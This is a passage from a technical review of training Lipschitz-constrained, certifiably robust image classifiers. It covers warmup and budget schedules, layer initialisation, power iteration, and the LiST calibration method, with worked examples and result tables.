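Fazlyab and colleagues train without their certified-radius penalty for one epoch on MNIST and for ten epochs on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. One epoch is enough on MNIST because accuracy exceeds 90% by then. The full training runs last 500 epochs on MNIST, 400 on CIFAR-10 and 300 on Tiny-ImageNet.

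They call the phase necessary because training ended at a much lower accuracy or failed altogether if the penalty started before the network had learned to classify better than chance. They give no accuracy figures for either outcome. The three-weight example would lead one to expect these results, though their penalty is different.

Their penalty applies only to correctly classified images, much like the scaled offset of Tsuzuku and colleagues. They still needed a phase without the penalty, so such a rule does not always remove the need for a schedule.

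A penalty-free phase that was too long could also prevent robust training. In some cases the penalty was large compared with the classification loss, yet training could not raise certified robust accuracy. Fazlyab and colleagues give no figures for this either and do not explain it, but the penalty's formula suggests a reason. On CIFAR-10, a correctly classified image adds −15 times its smoothed radius to the loss, with t = 5, as long as its certified radius is at most 0.2. If the correct logit leads all nine others by 10 and the Lipschitz bound for each pair is 1,000, the certified radius is 0.01, the smoothed radius is 0.01 − log(9)/5, or about −0.43, and the penalty is 6.4. Halving all the bounds would lower the penalty by only 0.15, compared with 1.5 if the bounds were 100. The penalty may therefore be large but almost flat if the Lipschitz constant grows too much before the penalty starts.

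A gradual penalty ramp might not work well with this method, because small values of λ produced no certificates. The table shows results, in percent, for networks trained with different final penalty weights, all with a ten-epoch penalty-free phase.

| Data | λ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 82.87 | 73.57 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 15 | 74.82 | 72.31 | 64.16 |
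| Tiny-ImageNet | 100 | 41.22 | 30.58 | 0.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 130 | 24.44 | 23.2 | 17.8 |

Certified robust accuracy rises from zero to nearly its best value between the two weights on each dataset. A ramp towards λ = 15 on CIFAR-10 would therefore spend at least its first third at weights that give no certificates when held fixed throughout training. During that time, the Lipschitz constant could grow much as it does without a penalty. Fazlyab and colleagues did not test this, and each of these results comes from a single random seed.

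### Radius ramps for GloRo, EMMA and BRONet

The losses for GloRo, EMMA and BRONet also contain a target radius or an offset derived from one, so a radius ramp can be added to each. Its effect depends on the loss. With ε = 0, EMMA's offsets vanish and its loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. BRONet's loss keeps its temperature and annealing factor, so it still gives less weight to easy images.

GloRo keeps its extra class even when ε = 0. The extra class then has the same logit as the runner-up, so for a correctly classified image the runner-up's logit enters the loss twice. For the earlier example with logits 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1, the loss is 1.109, compared with 0.828 for ordinary cross-entropy and 1.161 for GloRo at ε = 36/255. Ramping ε from zero to 36/255 therefore changes the loss for this image only slightly.

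The ramp has a larger effect on how strongly the loss penalises a high Lipschitz constant. In GloRo, the constant enters the loss only as a multiple of ε, so the loss does not penalise it at ε = 0. BRONet's layers fix its constant, so a ramp changes only the margin that the loss requires.

### Scheduled budgets in adversarial training

The perturbation budget in adversarial training plays a similar role to the target radius, although adversarial training does not bound the Lipschitz constant. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) compared constant budgets with budgets that rise during training, and reported clean and robust accuracy.

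A model with a single weight θ shows why a large budget slows the start. Take the input x = 1 and the loss log(1 + e^(θx)), which falls as θ becomes more negative. An attacker who can move x by up to ε raises the loss to

log(1 + e^(θ + ε|θ|)).

As θ decreases from zero, the loss initially falls at a rate of 0.5 without an attack, but only 0.2 when ε = 0.6. When ε = 1.2, the loss rises in both directions, so θ = 0 is optimal and the model ignores the input. Liu and colleagues proved that, for linear models, a constant classifier is always optimal when the budget is large enough. No schedule can help in that case, because the problem lies in the final objective.

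Their proof does not cover deep networks, but experiments showed a similar slow start. During the first 2,000 updates of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, larger budgets gave smaller gradients, kept the weights closer to their starting values, and made the training error fall more slowly. In narrow networks with large budgets, all the neurons in one layer could become inactive for every training image, so that no gradient reached the earlier layers and the network's output was constant.

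Liu and colleagues raise the budget over a warmup of D epochs. At epoch d, their linear schedule sets it to

ε_min + (ε_max − ε_min) d/D,

and cuts the result off at zero and at the target ε. A negative ε_min delays the start. With D = 40, ε_min = −ε/2 and ε_max = 3ε/2, the budget starts to rise at epoch 10 and reaches its target at epoch 30, like the delayed ramp described above. The cosine schedule replaces d/D with (1 − cos(πd/D))/2, which starts more gently: a quarter of the way through, this factor is 0.15 instead of 0.25.

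The table shows mean accuracy in percent for single networks. The budget limits the change in each pixel value to 0.4 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the lowest mean accuracy under any of five attacks, including AutoPGD, which adjusts its own step size, and Square Attack, which does not use gradients.

| Data and network | Budget during training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
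|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | Constant | 98.44 | 80.42 |
| MNIST, LeNet | Cosine | 98.92 | 83.22 |
| MNIST, LeNet | Linear | 98.94 | 82.95 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | Constant | 71.75 | 41.35 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | Cosine | 74.94 | 41.12 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | Linear | 76.44 | 41.61 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | Constant | 81.38 | 42.74 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | Cosine | 81.57 | 43.84 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | Linear | 81.45 | 44.31 |

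The benefit depends on the network. With the linear schedule, VGG gained 4.7 percentage points of clean accuracy but almost no robustness, while ResNet18 gained 1.6 points under attack and almost no clean accuracy. Liu and colleagues state that both schedules beat a constant budget in all cases, but the cosine schedule on VGG did slightly worse under one attack, a difference within the variation between runs.

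Resetting the budget and the learning rate twice during training, and combining three networks, one saved at the end of each period, gave higher robust accuracy. With this method, the lowest accuracy under attack for ResNet18 was 49.32% with linear ramps and 49.02% with a constant budget. Most of the improvement over single networks therefore came from the resets and the combination, not from raising the budget gradually.

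Schedules also made training less sensitive to the learning rate. Liu and colleagues tried constant learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.001 on MNIST and found that gradually raising the budget sped up training at low rates and prevented divergence at high ones. A comparison at a single learning rate can therefore make a schedule look more or less useful than it is. Warming up the learning rate instead of the budget did not give similar benefits.

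Liu and colleagues consider it necessary to increase the budget gradually for small networks, in which whole layers are more likely to become inactive. Pruning a large robust network can produce a small robust one, but training a small network with a constant budget often fails to find suitable weights, even though they exist.

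## Initialisation and reinitialisation

The starting weights determine how much of the input signal reaches the logits at first. Training may later reset some or all of the weights, which discards part of what the network has learned. Many Lipschitz methods also use auxiliary variables, such as the vector with which power iteration estimates a spectral norm. Training can keep this vector between updates or redraw it each time, and redrawing it changes only the estimate of the Lipschitz bound.

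### Signal decay in AOL and SLL networks

Ordinary networks usually start with independent random weights whose variance keeps signals at about the same size from layer to layer. For a ReLU layer with n inputs, the standard choice is a variance of 2/n, known as Kaiming or He initialisation. The factor of 2 compensates for ReLU, which sets about half the values to zero and so halves their mean square.

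Juston, Norris and colleagues (2025) show in *1-Lipschitz Network Initialization for Certifiably Robust Classification Applications* that the initial variance of the weights θ does not affect the size of the signals in AOL layers. An AOL layer multiplies its input by θD^(−1/2), where the diagonal matrix D is computed from θᵀθ. Multiplying θ by 10 multiplies D by 100 and divides D^(−1/2) by 10, so θD^(−1/2) stays the same. The same holds for SLL's scaling when its adjustable parameters q_i start at one.

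The variance of the effective weights therefore depends only on the size of the layer. For n inputs and d outputs, Juston and colleagues derive

1 / (d + (n − 1) g(d)), with g(d) = 2Γ((d + 1)/2) / (√π Γ(d/2)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For large d, g(d) is about 0.8√d. The term d comes from the length of each column of θ, and the other term from its overlaps with the n − 1 other columns. A wide random matrix has many small overlaps, and AOL shrinks the columns as if these overlaps all added up in the worst way.

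Multiplying this variance by n/2 gives the share of the signal's variance that a plain ReLU layer with zero biases passes on. This share is 2.6% for a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, and 0.7% for the width of 8,192 that Juston and colleagues used in a simulation.

The formula is only approximate, because it replaces the average of a ratio with a ratio of averages. The Lipschitz bound implies an exact upper limit of ½ on the share. No singular value of the effective matrix exceeds one, so the squared entries of the matrix add up to at most d. There are dn entries, so their mean square is at most 1/n, and multiplying by n/2 gives the limit. The formula exceeds this limit for a layer with many inputs and one output, where it gives 0.785 although the true share is ½.

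Even mild shrinkage compounds over many layers. If each layer kept 80% of the variance, about 1.2% would remain after 20 layers. Under these assumptions, a plain 1-Lipschitz ReLU layer can keep at most half the variance, so at most about a millionth would remain after 20 layers. Gradients shrink in the same way during backpropagation, so the early layers barely change under plain gradient descent.

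Juston and colleagues propose random starting biases to offset the loss of variance. If each layer keeps a share r of the variance, biases with variance 1 − r bring the total back to one. With r = 0.8, the biases need a variance of 0.2, and after 20 layers only 1.2% of the signal's variance comes from the input. The rest comes from the biases, which are the same for every image, so the differences between images still fade. The biases do not restore the gradients either, a problem which the researchers leave to future work. They simulated signals and gradients but did not test how well such networks classify images.

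The analysis also leaves out the SLL layer's skip connection. With random starting weights, the layer subtracts only a small term from its input because D is large. For a width of 512, the variance formula implies that the average eigenvalue of the layer's Jacobian is about 0.95. A residual SLL network therefore loses far less of its signal in each layer than a plain one.

### Starting scale in LDLT layers

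A later parameterisation does respond to the starting scale. Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026), in *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network Weight Parameterization Initialization*, studied layers with the weight matrix

γW(αI + WᵀW)^(−1/2),

where α and γ are positive. This maps each singular value s of W to γs/√(α + s²), which is always below γ. Larger starting weights bring the singular values closer to γ and so preserve more of the signal. With α = γ = 1, random weights with a standard deviation of 1/√n gave an output variance of about 0.41 for inputs of variance one, and weights ten times larger gave about 0.9. Over 20 layers without activations, these factors would leave about 0.000002% and 12% of the variance.

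With large starting weights, training can hardly change the singular values, because the map flattens as s grows. Its slope is 0.35 at s = 1 but only 0.001 at s = 10. Training can still rotate the directions in which the matrix stretches its input, but a gradient step of a given size also rotates them less.

To test the theory, Juston and colleagues trained networks to recognise simulated particle collisions that produce Higgs bosons. They used 100,000 training examples, five starting scales from 1 to 10, six depths from 5 to 30 layers, two optimisers and five-fold cross-validation, making 300 runs in total. They measured AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

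Larger starting scales gave a lower test AUC with both optimisers, contrary to what the variance calculation suggested. With plain stochastic gradient descent, performance fell to about the level of guessing. AdamW did better throughout. Initial gradients were about ten times smaller at scale 10 than at scale 1, but AdamW can largely compensate for this because it divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size. Test AUC fell somewhat with depth but did not collapse as predicted, and Juston and colleagues could not explain why. Preserving variance at the start is therefore a poor guide to final accuracy, at least for these layers. The experiment did not measure adversarial robustness.

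### Orthogonal starting weights

Starting with an orthogonal matrix avoids the decay caused by the weights, because such a matrix preserves the length of every vector. This also works for AOL. Prach and Lampert (2022) point out in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* that if the columns of θ are orthonormal, D is the identity and the layer uses θ unchanged. The decay that Juston and colleagues describe therefore results from independent random weights rather than from AOL itself.

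The next table compares initialisations for plain layers with 512 inputs, 512 outputs and zero biases. The figure for spectral normalisation follows from random matrix theory. The largest singular value of a large square random matrix is about twice the root mean square of all its singular values, so dividing the matrix by the largest one makes their mean square about 1/4.

| Start and activation | Share of mean square kept per layer | Share kept after ten layers |
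|---|---|---|
| Random weights, AOL, ReLU | 2.6% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Random weights, spectral normalisation, ReLU | 12.5% | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Orthogonal weights, ReLU | 50% | 0.1% |
| Orthogonal weights, MaxMin | 100% | 100% |

Orthogonal initialisation preserves the whole signal only if the activation does too. Anil and colleagues connect this with dynamical isometry, a state in which all singular values of the network's Jacobian are close to one. They cite earlier work in which starting in this state sped up training by orders of magnitude. Orthonormal weights with GroupSort can maintain this state throughout training, whereas ReLU networks cannot reach it. Anil and colleagues did not test whether maintaining it speeds up training further.

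Without a constraint or penalty, the Lipschitz constant soon grows enough to outweigh a small initial value, as described in the section on warmup. Conventional initialisation may not give a small bound. For ResNet50, Khromov and Singh found a product bound of about 10²⁷ before training.

With a penalty, the starting weights can also determine whether the network learns at all. In the three-weight example from the section on warmup, the weights collapse to zero when they start at 0.4 but grow to a useful size when they start at 0.5, so larger starting weights can replace a penalty-free phase.

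### Initialisation and skip connections in the paraunitary study

Most Lipschitz networks in 2021 had fewer than ten layers. Su, Byeon and Huang (*Scaling-up Diverse Orthogonal Convolutional Networks with a Paraunitary Framework*, 2021) trained networks with up to 34 layers and compared several orthogonal initialisations. A convolution is paraunitary if its matrix at every frequency preserves the length of vectors. Su and colleagues build such convolutions from a chain of simpler ones, each defined by an orthogonal matrix. They showed how to choose the initial matrices so that the chain reduces to a single orthogonal matrix Q, which mixes the channels at each pixel separately. Any orthogonal initialisation method can then supply Q.

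The table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 for four initialisation methods: the identity, a permutation of the channels, a uniformly random orthogonal matrix, and a "torus" start, which rotates pairs of channels by random angles. The attack is projected gradient descent with a budget of 36/255.

| Start | 10 layers, clean | 10 layers, attack | 22 layers, clean | 22 layers, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
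| Uniform | 83.58 | 73.20 | 87.55 | 75.71 |
| Torus | 82.40 | 72.50 | 88.12 | 75.43 |
| Permutation | 83.18 | 73.16 | 87.82 | 76.46 |
| Identity | 83.29 | 73.49 | 87.82 | 75.49 |

The results are too close to rank the methods. The largest difference in any column is 1.2 percentage points. With 10,000 test images, sampling error alone is about 0.4 points for each figure, and training with another random seed can add more. Su and colleagues call the identity best for deep networks in their main text, but in their appendix they prefer the permutation, which has the highest accuracy under attack at 22 layers.

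Skip connections mattered far more. The 22-layer network reached 69.59% clean accuracy and 59.22% under attack without them. Splitting the channels into two groups, processing each separately and joining the results gave 75.21% and 66.00%. Additive skip connections gave 87.82% and 76.46%. To keep the Lipschitz bound, the additive version computes a weighted average,

αf₁(x) + (1 − α)f₂(x),

where f₁ and f₂ are the two branches and training chooses α between 0 and 1.

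Orthogonal layers already prevent vanishing gradients, the problem that skip connections are often said to solve. Averaging the two branches of a skip connection can even shorten the signal when their outputs differ. The 18-point improvement in clean accuracy therefore suggests that preserving the length of signals and gradients is not enough to make a deep network easy to train. None of these accuracies under attack is certified. Su and colleagues normalised the input images for their residual networks, which improved accuracy under attack but increased the Lipschitz bound.

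### Carrying over or redrawing the power-iteration vector

Power iteration needs a starting vector each time the weights change. Training can reuse the vector from the previous step, which usually still points roughly in the right direction because one update changes the weights only slightly. Prach and Lampert note that Lipschitz-margin training and GloRo can spread the iteration over training steps in this way.

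A new random vector needs many more rounds of power iteration than one carried over from the previous update. For example, a 512 × 512 matrix might have one singular value of 1 and all the others at 0.9. A random vector typically has about 4% (1/√512) of its length along the top singular direction. Power iteration from such a vector estimates the largest singular value as 0.900 after one round, 0.990 after 20 and 0.9998 after 30. With one round per layer, the estimated product of the largest singular values of ten such layers would be 0.35 instead of 1. If the weights hardly change, a carried-over vector reaches the accuracy of 20 rounds after 20 updates, with a twentieth of the computation per update.

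A spectral-norm penalty behaves much like weight decay if power iteration restarts from a fresh random vector and runs for too few rounds to converge. This is because, for a weight matrix W, the average of ‖Wv‖² over random unit vectors v is the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of columns.

Carrying the vector over also has a risk. If the direction that W stretches most changes, the estimate can take many updates to catch up. Suppose a matrix has singular values 2 and 1, and the vector has converged until its component along the weaker direction is 1/10,000 of its component along the stronger one. If training then raises the smaller singular value to 2.2, the estimate stays below 2.01 for about 40 updates with one round each, and approaches 2.2 only after about 60. During this time, a spectral-norm penalty mostly shrinks the wrong direction, and a spectrally normalised layer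 has a Lipschitz constant up to 10% above its limit. A new vector with equal components in both directions gives an estimate of 2.196 after ten rounds.

Training could combine the two approaches by carrying one vector over between steps and occasionally running several rounds of power iteration from a new one. Both estimates are lower bounds on the spectral norm, so the larger is always the more accurate, but neither is safe to use for a certificate. It is not established how the choice of vector affects the accuracy or robustness of trained networks. CLIP involves a similar choice between moving its old input pairs and drawing new ones.

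### Resetting weights and starting from a pretrained network

When adding a Lipschitz penalty to a trained network, one can keep the existing weights, reset only the last layer, or restart from random weights. Keeping the weights preserves useful features but also a large Lipschitz bound, which the penalty must reduce. The bound is the product of the layers' spectral norms, so resetting the last layer changes only one factor. If five layers each have a spectral norm of 5, the bound is 3,125, and resetting the last layer to a norm of 1 still leaves 625. Restarting from random weights removes the growth in the bound from earlier training, but also everything the network has learned.

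Rescaling a trained ReLU network until its product bound is one does not make it more robust, because the margins shrink by the same factor. Prach and Lampert report that rescaling only after training gives unsatisfactory results because it greatly reduces the range of the outputs, though they give no figures. Replacing each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one changes the predictions. A singular value of 0.01 becomes 1, so the layer passes on at full strength a signal it had learned to suppress.

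There appears to be no published controlled comparison of these options, so it is unclear whether resetting weights improves clean accuracy or robustness. The penalty-free phase used by Fazlyab and colleagues suggests that some ordinary training first can help, but they did not test whether the benefit comes from the learned features or from larger weights. Yin and Lesage-Landry's convex method starts from trained networks and never resets their weights, and its results varied with the starting network.

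An experiment could separate these explanations by training one network without a penalty for ten epochs and then starting the penalty from five different sets of weights:

| Run | Weights when the penalty starts |
|---|---|
| Continue | The trained weights |
| Continue, rescaled | The trained weights, with each layer scaled back to its starting spectral norm |
| Reset last layer | The trained weights, except for a new random last layer |
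| Restart | New random weights |
| Restart, rescaled | New random weights, with each layer scaled to its trained spectral norm |

The features matter if both runs with the trained features do better than both restarts, and the size of the weights matters if the runs with large spectral norms do better whatever their features. All five runs should clear the optimiser's running averages, because AdamW would otherwise carry information from the earlier phase into only some of the runs. They should also use the same images in the same order and the same number of penalised epochs. A further restart with ten extra penalised epochs would show whether the continued runs do better only because they trained for longer.

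The penalty weight and learning rate need tuning separately for each run, since a single setting could favour a particular initialisation. Several random seeds are also necessary, because differences of one percentage point or less could be due to chance. Clean accuracy, accuracy under AutoAttack and certified robust accuracy should be measured on the same test images for every network, with the same method for bounding the Lipschitz constant.

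## Calibration and the choice of the Lipschitz constant

Rescaling a network's logits changes its softmax probabilities but not its predictions or certified radii. Chiron and colleagues use this in LiST (Lipschitz Scaling Training), a July 2026 method that adjusts the Lipschitz constant L during training until the network's probabilities match how often its predictions are correct.

### Measuring calibration

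A classifier's confidence in a prediction is the probability it gives to the predicted class. The classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every level, so that 80% of predictions made with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration does not require high accuracy. With ten equally frequent classes, a classifier that gives every class 10% probability on every image is perfectly calibrated but right only 10% of the time.

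The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts N test predictions into bins by confidence and computes

ECE = Σ (n_m/N) |conf_m − acc_m|,

where bin m contains n_m predictions with mean confidence conf_m and accuracy acc_m. The signed version leaves out the absolute value, so a positive result means over-confidence and a negative one under-confidence.

Suppose 100 predictions fall into two bins:

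| Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.60 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| 60 | 0.90 | 0.80 | +0.10 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.10, but the signed error is −0.04 + 0.06 = 0.02 because the differences partly cancel. *V-ECE* (2026) proposes reporting over-confidence and under-confidence separately, which here gives 0.06 and 0.04. Chiron and colleagues argue that such cancellation is rare in practice because most networks err in the same direction at all confidence levels.

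The signed error equals the mean confidence minus the accuracy for any choice of bins. A network with an accuracy of 63.1% and a signed error of −23.0 percentage points therefore has a mean confidence of 40.1%.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2017, divides the logits of a trained network by a number T before softmax. A T above one lowers the confidence and a T below one raises it. One chooses the T that minimises cross-entropy on a calibration set of labelled images kept out of training. The minimum is easy to find because the cross-entropy is a convex function of 1/T.

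Dividing the logits by T divides both the margin M and the constant L by T, so the certified radius stays the same:

(M/T) / (√2 L/T) = M / (√2 L).

For example, a two-class network with L = 4 and a margin of 1.4 has a confidence of 80% and a certified radius of 0.247. Setting T = 2 halves the margin to 0.7 and the constant to 2, which lowers the confidence to 67% but leaves the radius at 0.247. Temperature scaling can therefore calibrate a network without affecting its robustness. To improve robustness, one has to control L during training.

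Rescaling can still affect how robust a network appears under attack. When confidence is close to 100%, the gradient of the cross-entropy is tiny, and an attack that follows it may fail even though adversarial examples exist. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports that calibrating the temperature of over-confident models before the attack was enough to significantly reduce their measured robustness. For an under-confident model, the attacker had to optimise the temperature specifically for the attack. AutoAttack offers some protection against this problem because one of its four attacks uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues explain in *RobustBench* (2021).

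### Under-confidence under a tight constraint

A small Lipschitz constant limits how far apart the logits can be, and so how confident the network can be. The two closest CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are about 2.75 apart. If a network with L = 1 classifies both correctly, their certified neighbourhoods cannot overlap, so at least one of the two radii is at most 1.375. The margin at that image is then at most √2 × 1.375, or 1.94, and the confidence at most 87%, even if the image clearly shows its class. With L = 32, the same argument allows a margin of 62, which does not limit confidence in practice.

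Trained networks often stay far below this limit. The 1-Lipschitz network in the CIFAR-10 example from Brau and colleagues has a margin of 0.34. If the correct logit leads each of the nine others by that much, softmax gives the correct class a probability of 13.5%, barely more than the 10% of a random guess.

Chiron and colleagues argue that under-confidence is unavoidable when L is too low, because the true class probabilities can change sharply between similar images and an overly constrained network can only learn a smoothed version of them. This applies only while L stays fixed, since temperature scaling can raise the confidence after training. For a 1-Lipschitz network trained on CIFAR-10, they found that the best value of 1/T was about 1.85, which makes the network 1.85-Lipschitz.

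A new network trained with L = 1.85 would not be calibrated. Among networks trained with different fixed constants, the ECE was lowest at about L = 32. Chiron and colleagues attribute the difference between these two constants mainly to accuracy. The 1-Lipschitz network is right only 63% of the time, so its mean confidence needs to rise only to 63%. A network trained with a larger constant is more accurate, so its confidence needs to be higher. The calibrated constant therefore has to be found during training.

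### How LiST adjusts the constant

LiST keeps 10% of the training images as a calibration set and repeats three steps:

1. Train the network for one epoch on the other 90% with the current constant L.
2. Find the temperature T that minimises cross-entropy on the calibration set.
3. Replace L with L/T and rescale the layers to match.

The network is under-confident if T = 0.5, and L doubles; if T = 1.25, it is over-confident and L falls by 20%. The network is an 18-layer residual network with orthogonal convolutions, and each layer gets the constant L^(1/18). At L = 34.66, each layer can stretch distances by a factor of up to 1.22.

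An untrained network gives all classes similar probabilities, so T is below one and L rises quickly. The larger L gives the network more freedom to fit the data, much like a warmup schedule but without a preset timetable. Once the network has learned to tell the classes apart, it becomes over-confident on images outside its training set. T then exceeds one, and L shrinks until T is close to one. On CIFAR-10, runs that started at L = 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 ended within 3% of each other.

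Training stops when the highest and lowest values of L over the last 30 epochs differ by less than 0.1%. Chiron and colleagues prefer this to a fixed number of epochs, which could end training before the certified radii stop growing. They also avoid stopping on validation loss, because it may level off or rise slightly while the network is still becoming more robust.

Their argument against stopping as soon as T is close to one is weaker. They point out that T = 0.99 hardly changes a small L but changes a large one considerably. But the relative change is 1% in both cases, and their own rule is also relative. A better argument is that small deviations accumulate. If T is 1.0001 after every epoch, L falls by 0.29% over the 30 epochs, so training continues under their rule even though T is almost one.

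After this first phase, LiST fixes L and trains for another 100 epochs on all the images, including the calibration set. On CIFAR-10, the first phase takes about 2,200 epochs, and a full run takes about 15 hours on one consumer graphics card, including the time spent evaluating the network on the test set after every epoch.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Chiron and colleagues compared LiST with networks trained at fixed constants and with several methods that do not constrain L, including the focal loss mentioned earlier. Label smoothing replaces the target probability of 100% with a slightly lower one. CAAT is a form of adversarial training designed to resist attacks on confidence. The table gives percentages averaged over three runs. The Euclidean budgets are 0.5 for AutoAttack and 36/255 (about 0.14) for the certificates.

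| Training | Clean accuracy | ECE | Signed error | AutoAttack accuracy | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.95 | 4.72 | 4.70 | 0.28 | – |
| Label smoothing | 93.11 | 6.00 | −4.81 | 0.57 | – |
| Focal loss | 93.08 | 1.68 | 1.63 | 0.13 | – |
| PGD adversarial training | 86.99 | 7.67 | 7.63 | 61.88 | – |
| CAAT | 88.83 | 8.30 | 8.29 | 58.08 | – |
| L = 1 | 63.14 | 23.02 | −23.02 | 47.45 | 55.89 |
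| L = 4 | 78.17 | 13.46 | −13.45 | 51.80 | 62.12 |
| L = 16 | 85.49 | 3.21 | −3.18 | 46.14 | 47.20 |
| L = 32 | 86.73 | 1.60 | 1.48 | 41.93 | 30.83 |
| L = 128 | 88.55 | 5.51 | 5.51 | 32.76 | 0.77 |
| LiST, no offset | 86.59 | 0.79 | −0.15 | 43.29 | 34.52 |
| LiST, offset 3 | 76.93 | 1.17 | 0.11 | 53.04 | 63.06 |

Certified robust accuracy exceeds AutoAttack accuracy in some rows only because the certificates cover a much smaller distance.

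A tighter constraint does not always make a network more robust. The network with L = 4 beats the one with L = 1 on clean accuracy, calibration and accuracy under attack, and also has the higher certified robust accuracy. Robust accuracy counts only correct predictions, so low clean accuracy lowers it. Among the images that each network classifies correctly, the share that withstands AutoAttack does fall steadily as L grows:

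| L | 1 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of correct predictions that withstand the attack | 75% | 66% | 54% | 48% | 37% |

From L = 1 to L = 4, the gain in clean accuracy outweighs this loss. The poor result at L = 1 fits Béthune and colleagues' theory, because training with L = 1 amounts to using a high loss temperature, which favours a large average margin over correct predictions. As L increases beyond 4, clean accuracy rises and robustness falls, which is the usual trade-off.

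LiST settled at L = 34.66 and had the lowest ECE in the comparison. PGD adversarial training had almost the same clean accuracy and 18.6 percentage points higher accuracy under AutoAttack, but it was over-confident and gives no certificates. The networks with fixed L trained for about as long as LiST, but the unconstrained networks trained for far fewer epochs (100 to 350).

The comparison of calibration favours LiST because none of the other methods used temperature scaling. Chiron and colleagues did this to measure how well each method calibrates a network by itself, but in practice one could use LiST's 5,000 calibration images to rescale any of the other networks after training. The network with L = 4 is almost uniformly under-confident, so a single temperature T would probably remove most of its 13.5% calibration error. The network would keep its AutoAttack accuracy of 51.8% and certified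 robust accuracy of 62.1%, both well above LiST's results without an offset.

Calibration therefore gives no reason to prefer L = 34.66 to L = 4. It identifies the constant at which no rescaling is necessary, a convenient default for someone who would otherwise have to train networks with many values of L. Chiron and colleagues call the criterion unsupervised, but finding T requires the labels of the calibration images.

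### Offset, training-set size and other datasets

Adding an offset to the training loss requires larger margins and makes LiST favour robustness. LiST fits T to the logits without the offset, so the network appears over-confident and L shrinks further. With an offset of 3, accuracy under AutoAttack rose by almost 10 percentage points and clean accuracy fell by about as much, while the ECE stayed close to 1%.

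LiST with the offset performed similarly to the network with a fixed L = 4. It had 1.2 points more accuracy under attack and 0.9 points more certified robust accuracy, but 1.2 points less clean accuracy. The main difference is that it needs no temperature scaling after training.

Chiron and colleagues also ran LiST without an offset on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Each cell below gives the result in percent before and after the final 100 epochs that include the calibration images.

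| Data | L | Clean accuracy | ECE | AutoAttack accuracy | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 34.66 | 86.87, 86.89 | 1.34, 1.27 | 41.49, 41.51 | 25.44, 25.78 |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.96 | 57.04, 57.33 | 1.52, 1.61 | 21.20, 21.30 | 10.07, 10.39 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 14.72 | 42.24, 42.76 | 2.42, 2.11 | 21.17, 21.50 | 12.34, 12.92 |

LiST remained well calibrated on the harder datasets, although these results come from single runs.

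It also worked with smaller training sets. The ECE never exceeded 2.62% with between 1,000 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. Cutting the training set from 50,000 to 10,000 images lowered L from 34.66 to 15.71 and clean accuracy from 86.9% to 77.4%, but raised certified robust accuracy from 25.8% to 37.6%. The calibrated constant therefore does not maximise certified robustness, as Chiron and colleagues acknowledge.

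They attribute the smaller constant to the task's lower complexity, but the classes and the test images were the same. More likely, a network fits a small training set more easily and becomes over-confident on other images, so LiST reduces L.

### Testing the claims for LiST

Certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 differs between the last table and the main comparison, at about 25.5% in one and 34.5% in the other, although the method, the number of images and the constant appear to be the same. Chiron and colleagues do not explain the gap, which is about five times the standard deviation of 1.76 points they report for the three runs in the main comparison.

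The discrepancy affects the comparison with fixed constants. The network with L = 32, close to LiST's constant, had a certified robust accuracy of 30.8%. LiST is therefore either 4 points better or 5 points worse, depending on which of its results one uses. Its advantage in ECE over this network also shrinks from 0.8 points to 0.3.

Chiron and colleagues prove that a calibrated constant exists if the trained network's logits change continuously with L and the fitted temperature T is below one for some small L and above one for some larger L. T then also changes continuously with L, so it must equal one somewhere in between. But training with random batches does not guarantee that the logits change continuously. The proof also doesn't show that LiST's updates converge, or that there is only one calibrated constant, though Chiron and colleagues conjecture that there is only one.

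The agreement between the four starting values only partly supports the conjecture. In all four runs, L rose above its final value and then shrank towards it, so the runs might have missed a second solution at a smaller L. The networks with fixed constants give some further support, because they changed from under-confident to over-confident only once. However, the change came between L = 16 and L = 32, below the 34.66 that LiST found. The exact value may therefore depend on how L changes during training, and Chiron and colleagues state that it also depends on the architecture, data augmentation and optimiser.

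The argument for returning the calibration images to training rests on a generalisation bound, an upper limit on the gap between performance on training data and on new data. The bound is proportional to L/√N for N training images. With L fixed, going from 45,000 to 50,000 images lowers the bound by about 5%. Chiron and colleagues conclude that the final phase "cannot harm generalization", but the gap can grow even when its upper limit falls. On CIFAR-100, the ECE rose slightly, from 1.52% to 1.61%.

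The final phase also brought small gains in clean accuracy, of 0.02 to 0.52 percentage points, compared with a standard deviation of 0.28 between runs in the main comparison. No control run used the 100 extra epochs without the calibration images, so it is unclear whether the gains came from the additional data or from longer training. The calibration images also can't serve as an independent check of the network's confidence once it has trained on them.

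### Calibration of adversarially trained networks

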